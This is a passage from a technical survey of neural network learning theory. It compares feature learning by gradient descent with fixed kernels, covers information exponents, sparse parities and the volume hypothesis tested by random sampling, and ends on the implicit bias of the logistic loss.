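A network can avoid this limit because gradient descent makes its hidden weights depend on the labels, starting with the first step. In one example, the network has one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x), and its output is initially zero. The inputs have independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and the labels are y = g(u·x). Under squared error, the first step moves each wⱼ by a multiple of aⱼE[yσ′(wⱼ·x)x].

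For Gaussian inputs, integration by parts gives E[F(x)x] = E[∇F(x)] for any well-behaved function F. Applying this to F(x) = g(u·x)σ′(w·x), we get

E[yσ′(w·x)x] = E[g′(u·x)σ′(w·x)]·u + E[g(u·x)σ″(w·x)]·w.

The term in w only changes the length of the weight vector. The term in u tilts the vector towards the hidden direction u or its opposite, depending on the signs. This happens to every neuron, even though a random weight vector starts almost at right angles to u.

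The size of the tilt depends on the target. Let w have length 1 and let ρ = u·w, which is typically about 1/√d. If z is a standard Gaussian variable, the coefficient of u is

E[g′(z)]E[σ′(z)] + ρE[g″(z)]E[σ″(z)] + ½ρ²E[g‴(z)]E[σ‴(z)] + …

The leading term comes from the linear part of the target and does not shrink as d grows. The next term, from the quadratic part, is about 1/√d, and the cubic term is about 1/d.

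In practice, the gradient is an average over n examples. Each contributes a vector of length about √d, so the average has a random error of length about √(d/n). The linear term exceeds this error once n is well above d, the quadratic term once n is well above d², and the cubic term once n is well above d³. If the target has a linear or quadratic part, the gradient therefore identifies its direction with far fewer examples than a kernel needs to fit the target's higher-degree parts.

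In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) analysed the case where the numbers of examples, input dimensions and neurons all grow in proportion. With so few examples, a rotation-invariant kernel can do no better than the best linear model. Ba and colleagues took one gradient step on the hidden weights, then fitted the outer weights to fresh examples by ridge regression. They proved that the step is close to a rank-one matrix, so it moves all the neurons along nearly the same line, and that this line is correlated with the linear part of the target.

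After a gradient step that was small compared with the initial weights, the model predicted better than one with random features, but no better than the best linear model. A step about as large as the initial weights could reduce its error below the limit for kernels. When the target and the neurons both used the S-shaped function erf, the test error fell in proportion to d/n, while the kernels' error stayed above a fixed positive value. The proof covers only certain pairs of target and nonlinear function, and Ba and colleagues expect that learning good features usually takes more than one step.

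### From a direction to a prediction

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, use the quadratic term instead. They first estimate the mean and linear part of the labels and subtract them, because the linear part would otherwise move every neuron along one line and obscure the smaller terms, which can reveal several directions. They then take one large gradient step on the hidden weights of a ReLU network. To leading order, the step moves each neuron's weight vector w along Hw, where H is the target's Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives) averaged over the inputs. For a single-index target, H = E[g″(z)]uuᵀ, so Hw points along u or −u whatever w was.

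Damian and colleagues set the weight decay in this step to cancel the initial weights, leaving only the gradient. They then draw new random biases bⱼ and train the outer weights alone. The hidden neurons now compute approximately σ(cⱼ(u·x) + bⱼ), which are random features of the single number u·x rather than of the d-dimensional input x. The rest of training therefore fits a curve in one variable, which takes few examples. Since this last stage is an ordinary random-feature model, the whole advantage comes from the gradient step that found the direction u.

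For a polynomial of degree p that depends on r directions, the theorem requires about d²r + drᵖ examples, while kernels need about dᵖ examples. The first count leaves out constants, logarithms and a factor that depends on how evenly H covers the directions. The theorem also requires H to have rank r, so that every relevant direction has some average curvature.

That condition matters for a cubic target in 100 dimensions. The obvious choice, g(z) = z³, fails it, because the second derivative is 6z, which averages to zero. The linear part of z³ would reveal u, but the procedure has already subtracted it. Adding a quadratic part solves the problem:

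g(z) = (z² − 1)/2 + (z³ − 3z)/√12.

This target has variance 1, half of it quadratic and half cubic, and its second derivative averages 1. With r = 1 and p = 3, the formula gives 100² + 100 = 10,100 examples. A rotation-invariant kernel needs about 100³ = 1,000,000. If the number of examples is well above 10,000 but well below 1,000,000, the theory predicts that the kernel will learn the quadratic half, miss the cubic half and have a test error of 0.5.

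The hundredfold difference describes how the two requirements scale with d, so it is not guaranteed at d = 100. The dimension count rules out a good kernel fit only up to roughly 171,600 examples, and the network's figure of 10,100 examples leaves out constants that Damian and colleagues don't specify.

The experiment used a smaller problem, with 10 input dimensions and a target that was half quadratic and half quartic. As the number of examples grew, the network's error above the noise level fell from 1 to almost 0 without levelling off at 0.5. A random-feature model and the NTK learned only the quadratic half.

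Another experiment tested the learned features more directly. After training a network on a target with quadratic and cubic parts, they refitted only its outer layer to the purely cubic target z³ − 3z along the same direction. If the original training had used at least d² examples, a handful of new ones were enough for better-than-trivial predictions. With very little original training, the refit needed about d³ new examples. Fixed features can't improve in this way, because training on one target leaves them unchanged for the next.

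### Information and generative exponents

The information exponent is used to study how many examples gradient descent needs when the target has no linear or quadratic part. One can write g as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials (z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and so on), which are uncorrelated with one another for Gaussian inputs. The information exponent is the lowest degree in the sum, not counting the constant. It is 3 for z³ − 3z but only 1 for z³, which equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z.

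Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, review the result that if the information exponent is p, stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once needs about d^(p−1) examples to find the direction u, or about d if that is more. At the start, the pull towards u is proportional to ρ^(p−1), so it is very weak when p is large. It strengthens as the weights turn towards u, so many small steps can succeed with fewer examples than the dᵖ that one large step needs. Once the weights are clearly correlated with u, about d further examples are enough to fit the curve.

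For a time, the information exponent seemed to limit gradient methods in general. Damian and colleagues proved a lower bound for algorithms that use the data only through noisy averages of the label times a function of the input. The first gradient of the squared error is such an average. Heuristically, the bound implies that these algorithms need at least about d^(p/2) examples to learn a Hermite polynomial of degree p.

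Using the same example twice gets around the limit. A step on the example (x, y) adds a multiple of yx to w. On the second step, w·x already depends on y, so the gradient contains y², y³ and higher powers of y. These powers can have a linear part even when y has none. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of yz is zero, but the average of y³z is 324. Cubing the label therefore makes the direction as easy to find as it is for a target with a linear part.

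The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. For polynomials it is at most 2. If it equals s, using each example twice can reduce the number of examples needed to about d^(s−1), or d if that is larger. Tsiolis and colleagues showed that this reduction depends on the learning rate. With small steps, the higher powers of y contribute too little to help, and the number of examples needed is again set by the information exponent.

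Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, studied how few examples are enough when computation must stay practical. With unlimited computation, about d examples are enough for any single-index model. Polynomial-time algorithms that learn from noisy averages of any function of the input and label need about d^(s/2) examples, or d if that is more. Chen and colleagues gave a gradient-based method for training a network with one hidden layer that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors for every s. No such method had previously done so for s of 3 or more. The method uses generalised gradients and deliberately perturbs the weights, so it is not the gradient descent that practitioners use.

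The table gives the number of examples for three targets, without constants or logarithms.

| Target g(z) | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Rotation-invariant kernel | Each example once | Each example twice | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d³ | d² | d | d |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | d⁴ | d³ | d | d |
| z²·exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | at least d⁴ | d³ | d³ | d² |

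The kernel needs the most examples in every row. For the last target with d = 100, it needs about 100 million examples to learn anything beyond the constant, compared with about 1 million for stochastic gradient descent and 10,000 for Chen and colleagues' algorithm. The last two methods both train a network with one hidden layer, so the difference between them comes from the design of the algorithm.

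### Sparse parities and staircases

Similar results hold when every input coordinate is +1 or −1 and the label depends on only a few of them. One example is a sparse parity, the product of P coordinates in unknown positions. With 100 coordinates and P = 4, there are 3,921,225 possible parities, all uncorrelated with one another. By the same counting argument as before, any fixed kernel with 10,000 examples explains at most 0.26% of the variance of such a parity, averaged over the possible positions.

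But parities are also hard for gradient descent to learn. No smaller group of the P coordinates is correlated with the label, so the gradient provides almost no signal until the weights pick out all P at once. Transforming the label doesn't help, because the label is always +1 or −1, and any function of it is therefore a rescaled and shifted copy. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, note that researchers believe learning a noisy parity takes computing time of order d^P.

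A staircase function adds the missing intermediate steps. One of Joshi and colleagues' examples is

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄,

where the four coordinates again sit in unknown positions. The coordinate x₁ is correlated with the label on its own, so its weights grow first. Once the hidden neurons respond to x₁, the term x₁x₂ gives the weights on x₂ a gradient to follow, and so on up the staircase. A fixed kernel gets no such help with the last term, which makes up a quarter of the variance and is a four-coordinate parity.

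The leap exponent is the largest number of new coordinates that the learner must pick up at once when it learns them in the best possible order. It is 1 for the staircase. It is 3 for the sum of all four products of three coordinates chosen from the same four, because every term contains three coordinates. Joshi and colleagues measured complexity by the number and precision of the averages that an algorithm requests. With the squared error, the complexity is of order d for the staircase and d³ for the other function. If the algorithm must choose all the averages in advance, which is roughly like taking a single gradient step, the complexity of the staircase rises to order d⁴. So for the staircase, the advantage depends on taking many steps, each building on the last.

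The loss function matters too. With the absolute error instead of the squared error, both functions have a complexity of only about d, because the gradient then depends nonlinearly on the label. The complexity measure assumes worst-case errors in the averages, so it is only a guide to real training. Joshi and colleagues checked it for stochastic gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer in the mean-field regime. Targets with a leap exponent of 1 took about d steps, while training on targets with higher exponents stayed stuck for longer.

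For feature learning to help, the target therefore needs a simpler part that helps the network learn the rest, in addition to having few relevant coordinates. Researchers don't know how often real data have this structure. Targets built up over many layers also raise a question about depth.

### A threshold for training on the same data throughout

Most of these results concern algorithms that use each example once or twice, or take a single large step. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) studied gradient descent that starts from random weights and uses the whole training set at every step. The network has one hidden layer, the inputs are Gaussian, and the label depends on a few directions in the input space. The number of examples is δ times the input dimension, with δ held fixed as both grow.

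They separate easy directions from hard ones. A direction is hard if the average position along it is zero even given the label and the positions along the other relevant directions. For y = (u·x)², u is hard because the sign of u·x can't be determined from the label. If the label is a symmetric function of two coordinates, their sum is generally an easy direction and their difference a hard one.

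According to earlier work that Montanari and Wang cite, gradient descent learns the easy directions within a fixed number of steps, however large d is. They proved that after any fixed number of steps the weights are still almost orthogonal to the hard directions. By then the gradient is small, and progress depends on the curvature of the loss. If δ is above a threshold, the loss curves downwards along a direction correlated with the hard ones, and gradient descent can slowly move along it. Below the threshold, no such direction exists. The threshold depends on the loss, the activation function, the learning rate and the initial weights, and can be calculated numerically.

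For y = (u·x)² and a network with a single neuron, the calculated threshold is about 6.0 examples per dimension, which agreed well with simulations in 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions. This is about 12 times as many examples as the best known efficient algorithm needs (0.5 per dimension), but still far fewer than a kernel needs. In 1,000 dimensions, a kernel has to cover 500,499 independent quadratic functions. With 6,000 examples, the network's threshold, a kernel could account for little more than 1% of the target's variance.

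A run in these simulations counted as a success if the correlation between the weights and u reached at least 0.5, regardless of the test error. In one run with 5,000 dimensions and 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell at first while the test loss hardly moved. Later the weights aligned with u and the gap between the two losses closed, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Both losses levelled off at about 0.6 despite this alignment, presumably because one neuron can't represent a square.

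The results on the curvature after a fixed number of steps are proved, but the claim that this curvature controls what gradient descent does much later rests on a heuristic argument and the simulations.

### The objection that the proofs change the algorithm

Practitioners usually start from standard random weights, train all the layers together and reuse the same data many times, but the theorems mostly cover other procedures. Damian and colleagues train the layers in separate stages, redraw the biases in between and cancel the initial weights. Ba and colleagues fit the outer layer to fresh data. Many results on stochastic gradient descent assume that each example is used only once, and most proofs cover training only until the network has learned the target, not further training that fits noise.

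In Damian and colleagues' setting, a statistician could estimate H directly by averaging y(xxᵀ − I) over the examples, then take its leading eigenvectors and fit a polynomial along them. This method uses the same information as their gradient step but needs no network. Damian and colleagues also cite an algorithm, not based on gradient descent, for which the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to d. On this reading, the theorems show that fixed kernels are inefficient for such targets, which is a weaker claim than that ordinary gradient descent learns them well.

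Telgarsky, in *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, a set of slides that cites work from 2025, lists a general separation between trained networks and their NTKs as an open problem, and calls it "forgotten". The known cases on the list are narrow:

- Glasgow (2024) proved a separation for stochastic gradient descent on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, where the target is a parity of two coordinates. The proof breaks down with standard initial weights, or with three or more coordinates.
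- Mean-field results require special data, one hidden layer and a modified form of gradient descent.
- Results based on classification margins depend on conditions on the initial weights and on how the network's output scales with its weights.

Under "unknown", Telgarsky puts practical fully connected networks, shallow or deep, and transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

Defenders of the view can fairly reply that a theorem about a single pass over the data may understate what ordinary training can do. Using each example once is usually a handicap, since a second pass can lower the requirement from d^(p−1) to d^(s−1). But repetition alone may not be enough. Tsiolis and colleagues point out that the best known guarantees for full-batch training with infinitesimally small steps still depend on the information exponent, even though such training reuses every example constantly.

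The initial weights are a smaller problem in some proofs than in others. Damian and colleagues pair up neurons so that the output starts at exactly zero, but they say simple changes to the proof would allow small random weights without this pairing. Montanari and Wang start from ordinary random directions. Telgarsky lists no comparable extension of Glasgow's result.

Training in stages is the hardest part of the objection to answer. Damian and colleagues leave joint training of both layers as an open problem because the layers then depend on each other in ways that are hard to control. Montanari and Wang avoid the issue by training only the hidden layer. Some evidence suggests that the tilt towards the relevant directions also occurs beyond a single step. Ba and colleagues trained the hidden weights of a network with 512 inputs on a target made of two ReLU neurons, until the training loss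 was below 0.001. The weights moved far from where they started and lined up with the target's two directions under the mean-field scaling, but they barely moved under the NTK scaling, even though the training loss fell just as low.

The case against fixed kernels on these targets is therefore much stronger than the case for standard training. The dimension count applies to every fixed kernel and requires no assumptions about network training. The derivation of the first gradient step shows that the labels move the hidden weights in a useful direction. But outside a few special cases, theorists have not yet proved that training all the layers together from standard initial weights turns this movement into the same advantage over fixed kernels.

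## The view that the architecture, not gradient descent, selects good solutions

A network's hidden weights can depend on the labels without gradient descent. Guess and check draws all the weights at random until a draw fits the training examples, so the labels determine which draw we keep.

If guess and check draws weights uniformly, it is equally likely to return any setting that fits. Its chance of returning a network that generalises is therefore the share of the volume of fitting weight settings that such networks occupy. According to the volume hypothesis, that share is large. Gradient descent would then usually reach a good solution because bad ones are rare, and its implicit regularisation would matter much less.

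### Why random weights favour simple functions

A simple function constrains only some of a large network's weights, and the rest can take any value. Consider again the parity of four coordinates out of 100. If s is the sum of the four relevant coordinates, four ReLU neurons are enough to compute it:

x₁x₂x₃x₄ = 1 − σ(s + 4) + 2σ(s + 2) − 2σ(s) + 2σ(s − 2).

A network with one layer of 100 hidden neurons can have 10,201 weights and biases, each a whole number from −4 to 4. Such a network computes the parity if four neurons have the right values (408 numbers), the other 96 have an outer weight of zero, and the output bias is 1. That fixes 505 numbers and leaves 9,696 free, so a random draw computes the parity with a probability of at least 9⁻⁵⁰⁵. This is tiny, but much larger than the 9⁻¹⁰²⁰¹ probability of any single setting of the weights and biases. A function that needs all 100 neurons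 leaves much fewer numbers free, so random draws produce it far less often.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, review evidence that the probability of a network with random weights computing a given function falls roughly exponentially with the length of the function's description. They regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of this bias towards simple functions. Whether a solution generalises depends on the target function as well as the training data. If the target were complicated, the same bias could mean that most of the volume consists of networks that fit the examples but predict badly.

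### How many examples guess and check needs

Let p be the probability that one random draw computes the target exactly. A network that mislabels more than a fraction ε of new inputs fits n independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). A network that computes the target always fits. Bad networks therefore make up, on average, at most e^(−εn)/p of the draws that fit. To bring this below δ, it is enough to have

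n = (log(1/p) + log(1/δ))/ε.

The same formula applies to a learner that has a list of 1/p candidate functions and picks any one that fits the examples. Pakman and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues, explain that guess and check needs 1/p draws on average to hit the target, so it tries at most about that many functions before it stops. For a given accuracy, the number of examples needed therefore grows with log(1/p), not with the number of weights.

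In the parity example, log(1/p) is at most 505 · log 9, or about 1,110. With 11,100 examples, guess and check has a 99% chance of returning a network that is at least 90% accurate. If every setting of the weights counted as a separate candidate, the formula would require 224,000 examples. The expected number of guesses could be as high as 10⁴⁸², so guess and check is not a practical way to train networks. Researchers use it to isolate the effect of the architecture.

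This count assumes that each weight takes one of a limited set of values. If weights can be any real number, a random outer weight is never exactly zero, so the networks that match the target exactly may have no volume. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solved this problem for ReLU networks of any depth. They switch off each surplus neuron with small incoming weights and a strongly negative bias, which leaves many of the other weights free. The weights that compute the target can vary slightly around their ideal values.

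Suppose a network of width w and depth ℓ can compute the target closely enough, and we draw a larger network, of width W and depth L, at random from those that fit n training examples. Madhow and Wang proved that the larger network's error rate is at most about wℓWL/n, ignoring logarithms and factors for the input and output dimensions. For w = 5, ℓ = 2, W = 100 and L = 5, wℓWL is 5,000, while the larger network has more than 40,000 weights. So the guarantee depends much more on the size of the smallest adequate network than a bound based on the number of weights would, but it still weakens as the larger network gets wider.

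The theorem extends to training sets with some wrong labels. If a fixed fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the theorem's upper bound on the error is roughly Wε at best, where W is the network's width. With 1% wrong labels and a width of 100, the bound is about 1, so it guarantees nothing.

### Guessing with up to 32 examples

Chiang, Ni and colleagues brought the volume hypothesis to wide attention with *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). They trained networks on very few examples using several methods that don't use gradients, including guess and check and a pattern search, which changes weights by trial and error. These methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and they concluded that generalisation doesn't depend strongly on the optimiser.

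Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced this result to the initial weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Such weights produce large outputs in LeNet, a small convolutional network, so by the time it classifies every training example correctly, the loss and its gradients are already close to zero and SGD practically stops.

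Peleg and Hein generated 2,000 LeNets with each method, all of which fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initial weights, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that draws smaller weights for neurons with more inputs, SGD averaged 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check stayed about the same, because multiplying all of a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change how a ReLU network without biases classifies its inputs. Chizat and colleagues had found that large initial weights make training lazier, so SGD may have done little feature learning in the original comparison.

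In another test, Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted all the training data, yet further training improved nearly all of them. In this setting, solutions that generalise well therefore took up only a small part of the volume of solutions that fit the data, contrary to the volume hypothesis.

Peleg and Hein also disputed a claim about width. Chiang and colleagues had reported that, among networks with similar training losses, guess and check did better in wider ones. To make the losses comparable, they had divided each network's output by the product of its layers' weight norms, which itself changes with width. When Peleg and Hein divided instead by an estimate of how steeply the output changes with the input, the trend reversed. Average test accuracy, which needs no such correction, hardly changed with width under guess and check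 but rose clearly under SGD. In the wider networks, SGD also left more distance between the training examples and the decision boundary.

Depth had a different effect. Guess and check did worse in deeper networks, and SGD did either worse or no better than in shallower ones. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture because both methods showed a similar pattern.

All of this evidence comes from two-class problems with at most 32 training examples from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10. The training sets are this small because guessing takes too many attempts on larger ones. Coin flips match 16 binary labels once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion. Randomly guessed networks can match the labels of structured data more often than coin flips do, but the number of guesses needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

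### Measuring volume without guessing

Physicists face a similar problem when they count a material's states at each energy level, because some states are too rare to find by chance. In *Density of states in neural networks*, Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) give the example of a single neuron with 100 weights, each +1 or −1. Visiting all 2¹⁰⁰ settings at one per nanosecond would take more than 10¹³ years. They instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate how many settings produce each level of training error. Testing the volume hypothesis also requires tracking test accuracy.

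Let g(A, Q) be the estimated number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The algorithm starts with g = 1 everywhere and then takes a random walk through the weights:

1. Change a few weights at random and calculate the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), and otherwise keep the old weights.
3. Multiply g at the current accuracies by a factor f greater than 1.

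Common combinations of accuracies quickly acquire large values of g, which pushes the walk towards rarer ones. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, the algorithm replaces f with its square root and continues. By the end, g is accurate up to a constant factor. Among networks that fit all the training data, guess and check would most likely produce one whose test accuracy has the largest g.

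Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied this method to a toy problem with 40 training points on two spiral arms in a plane. The networks had three or four hidden layers with six or eight neurons each. At the same training loss, randomly sampled networks averaged 83% to 87% test accuracy, while networks trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, averaged 71% to 78%. The typical network that fitted every training point generalised better with greater depth and worse with greater width.

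Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026) extended the approach to larger problems in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, where entropy means the logarithm of volume. Their version of the algorithm borrows from simulations of moving molecules. It uses gradients of the loss to move through the weights efficiently but still measures volume. They studied spirals, house prices, polymers, 250 training images from MNIST and 2,500 from CIFAR-10. At low training loss, the typical sampled network generally predicted at least as well as networks trained by SGD. The advantage was smaller in wider networks, and according to Pakman and colleagues, it disappeared in one example when the network was wide enough.

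These results may contradict Peleg and Hein's less directly than they seem to. Guess and check accepts any network that gets every training label right, however narrowly. Zhang and Yang and colleagues instead compared networks with low training loss. In Zhang's experiment the weights also had to stay within a fixed range, so a classifier could reach a low loss only by separating the training examples clearly. That requirement favours large margins, which accompanied SGD's better accuracy in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Sampling at low loss may therefore introduce some of the preference for large margins that guess and check lacks.

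A follow-up, *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), compared sampled and trained networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Both kinds of network generalised well at first. After memorising new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, fell to about 75%. Equal test accuracy therefore doesn't mean that sampling and training reach equivalent solutions.

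### Binary networks with up to 600 examples

Pakman and colleagues suspected that training set size explained the disagreement, since Peleg and Hein had used very few examples and Yang and colleagues had used many more. They tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, split equally among ten classes, from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images.

To make sampling feasible, they restricted every weight to +1 or −1. Their base network had two fully connected layers and one convolutional layer with six filters, about 76,000 weights in all. A deeper network had a second convolutional layer, and a wider one had twice as many hidden neurons in its first fully connected layer. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm with several random walks, which each covered part of the range of test accuracies and occasionally swapped networks with neighbouring walks. Each run with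 300 or 600 images took between 274 and 645 hours.

For comparison, they trained the same networks by gradient descent with BinaryConnect, which accumulates the updates in real-valued weights but uses only their signs to make predictions. The table shows test accuracy (%) for random sampling and for gradient descent on the full training set, with the gap in percentage points in brackets.

| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
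|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 (30.2) | 66.6 / 83.2 (16.6) | 75.0 / 88.5 (13.5) |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 (25.7) | 70.5 / 78.8 (8.3) | 72.9 / 85.5 (12.6) |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 (28.6) | 68.7 / 84.1 (15.4) | 77.1 / 89.0 (11.9) |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 (27.1) | 62.1 / 76.5 (14.4) | 67.3 / 76.4 (9.1) |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 (21.2) | 61.5 / 72.8 (11.3) | 65.6 / 71.0 (5.4) |
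| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 (27.8) | 62.0 / 77.5 (15.5) | 68.1 / 79.6 (11.5) |

Every gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30. Most of the narrowing happened between 30 and 300 images, and for the deeper network on MNIST the gap then grew from 8.3 points to 12.6. Small-batch SGD mostly had a smaller lead than full-batch gradient descent did, but SGD's lead also grew between 300 and 600 images in three of the six cases.

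The remaining gaps are large. Gradient descent with 300 images was more accurate than random sampling with 600 in all six rows, so random sampling needed more than twice as many images to match it. The trend on MNIST also depends on how the gap is measured. The base network's error under random sampling was 1.7 times that under gradient descent at 30 images, 2.0 times at 300 and 2.2 times at 600. On Fashion-MNIST this ratio fell, from 1.7 to 1.4 for the base network.

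Pakman and colleagues also found that the test accuracies of networks that fit the training data became more concentrated around their peak as the training set grew. They conclude that gradient descent's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data increase. The table suggests that this tends to hold up to 600 images, but it doesn't show that the gap eventually closes.

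The number of examples alone doesn't reconcile the earlier studies either. Yang and colleagues found no disadvantage for sampled networks with 250 MNIST images, whereas Pakman and colleagues found gaps of 8 to 17 points with 300. Zhang's sampled networks did better than trained ones with only 40 examples, but those examples lay in a plane, which 40 examples cover far more densely than the space of images. The studies also differ in the weights they allow, in whether they require zero training error or a low loss, and in how well they train the comparison networks. None of the experiments changes these factors one at a time.

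### Width hurts and depth helps in matrix factorisation

The effects of width and depth varied between experiments. Under random sampling, wider networks were less accurate in Zhang's experiments, about as accurate in Peleg and Hein's, and slightly more accurate in five of Pakman and colleagues' six comparisons. Deeper networks were more accurate in Zhang's experiments and less accurate in Peleg and Hein's, while Pakman and colleagues' results were mixed.

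Alexander and colleagues (2025) proved two results about guess and check for matrix factorisation, a common test case in the theory of neural networks. The task is to recover an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements, such as some of its entries. The model is a product of several weight matrices, with or without a nonlinear function between them. As the weight matrices get wider, guess and check becomes no better than chance on the unmeasured part of the unknown matrix. As the number of weight matrices grows, it recovers a suitably simple target perfectly in the limit.

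A small example without nonlinear functions shows why. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has first row (1, 2) and second row (2, ?), where the last entry is missing. If the matrix has rank one, its second row must be a multiple of the first, so the missing entry is 4.

Each entry in a product of two wide random matrices is a sum of many random terms, and as the width grows, the entries behave like independent Gaussian variables. Selecting the draws that match the three known entries therefore gives no information about the missing one. But in a product of many random matrices, one direction grows much faster than the others, so the product is almost rank one. In the draws that match the three known entries, the missing entry is then close to 4.

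Gradient descent that starts from small weights also tends towards low-rank matrices, even in wide models. The width theorem was, to Alexander and colleagues' knowledge, the first proof that guess and check does worse than gradient descent in some setting. The depth theorem shows that an architecture alone can also produce the right bias. Both theorems are limiting results for a simplified model, so they don't establish which effect is stronger in a network of ordinary width and depth.

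### When almost every exact fit is correct

Under stronger assumptions, the choice among interpolating solutions stops mattering after a finite number of examples. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, proved that a randomly chosen exact fit has zero test error, with probability 1, once the number of examples reaches

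(dimension of the weight space) − (dimension of the set of correct weights) + 1.

The correct weights are those for which the network computes the target at every input. The proof works by counting dimensions. Each new example adds an equation that the weights must satisfy, which lowers by at least one the dimension of the set of incorrect weights that still fit the examples. The correct weights satisfy every equation, so their set doesn't shrink. Once the incorrect set has a lower dimension than the correct one, it has no volume by comparison, just as a line has no area.

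For a one-layer network as large as the one in the parity example, and a target that four of its neurons can compute, the formula gives 506 examples. The network has 10,201 weights and biases, but most of them are free once the surplus neurons have an outer weight of zero. The theorem doesn't cover the parity itself, because it makes four assumptions:

- The labels contain no noise.
- Some setting of the network's weights computes the target exactly.
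- The network is an analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. This allows the sigmoid but rules out the ReLU.
- The inputs have a continuous distribution, so they can't be lists of +1 and −1.

The network must also fit real-valued labels to infinitely many decimal places, so each label carries far more information than a plus or minus sign. This is how 506 examples can be enough here when the counting argument needed 11,100. Yoshida and colleagues proved that weights within a small distance of an exact fit have small error with high probability, but they did not specify the constant in that probability.

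They tested the bound on linear networks, using guess and check to find weights with a training loss below 0.01. The average test loss was low once the number of examples reached the bound. In a similar experiment with LeNet on MNIST, guess and check took too much computation, so they used Adam for the main results and a pattern search as a further check. The main LeNet results therefore can't be used to separate the architecture's bias from the optimiser's.

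Where the theorem applies, gradient descent can do little better than random sampling once there are enough examples. With fewer examples, incorrect solutions can still dominate, and which solutions the optimiser tends to find can matter a great deal.

### What random sampling implies for kernels

Even if the volume hypothesis were true, networks could still need far fewer examples than kernels. In the parity example, guess and check reaches 90% accuracy with 11,100 examples. By the earlier counting argument, any fixed kernel with that many examples explains on average at most 0.28% of the label's variance. The network has this advantage without gradient descent because its hidden weights can still depend on the labels. On such problems, gradient descent would mainly serve to avoid an impossible number of guesses, though parities are hard for gradient descent too.

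The advantage disappears in very wide networks. Suppose we draw independent weights with mean zero and scale each layer's weighted sums by one over the square root of its width. As the hidden layers widen, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, with covariance given by the compositional kernel k. If we keep only the draws that fit the labels exactly, their average prediction is that of kernel regression with k and no ridge, by the standard formula for conditional Gaussian variables. A compositional random-feature model with unlimited features makes the same prediction, and a single network found by guess and check adds random variation to it. Under squared error, guess and check therefore does no better than this kernel on average, and for fully connected networks it faces the same degree barrier. The width theorem for matrix factorisation reflects the same effect,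 because the limiting kernel there treats the missing entries as unrelated to the known ones.

Some of the support for the volume hypothesis comes from Mingard and colleagues, who argued that SGD behaves almost like random sampling. Peleg and Hein point out that the approximation behind this argument requires infinite width. In that limit, a network that matched random sampling would have no advantage over its compositional kernel. If a very wide trained network predicts much better than that kernel, the volume of good solutions can't explain the difference, so something about training must.

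At ordinary widths, random sampling could perform anywhere between kernels and trained networks, or better than both. Pakman and colleagues found that it did clearly worse than gradient descent for small binary networks. They compared only those two methods, so their experiment doesn't show whether random sampling would beat a good fixed kernel on the same 600 images.

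## Which interpolating solution gradient descent reaches

With fixed features and squared error, gradient descent reaches the interpolating solution closest to the starting weights. If we could also identify the solution it reaches in networks that learn features, we could compare the two solutions directly, without following the training that led to them. This is possible in a few cases, mostly for classification with the logistic loss. In one of them, a network and a kernel method solve the same problem with different norms. For squared error, the most natural kind of answer fails even for a single neuron.

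### Maximum margin for linear classifiers

Suppose each input x has a label y of +1 or −1, and a linear classifier predicts y from the sign of w·x. The logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−u)), where u = y(w·x). This loss approaches zero as u grows but never reaches it. If some w classifies every training example correctly, making that w longer always lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the weights grow without limit under gradient descent, although the predictions depend only on the direction of w.

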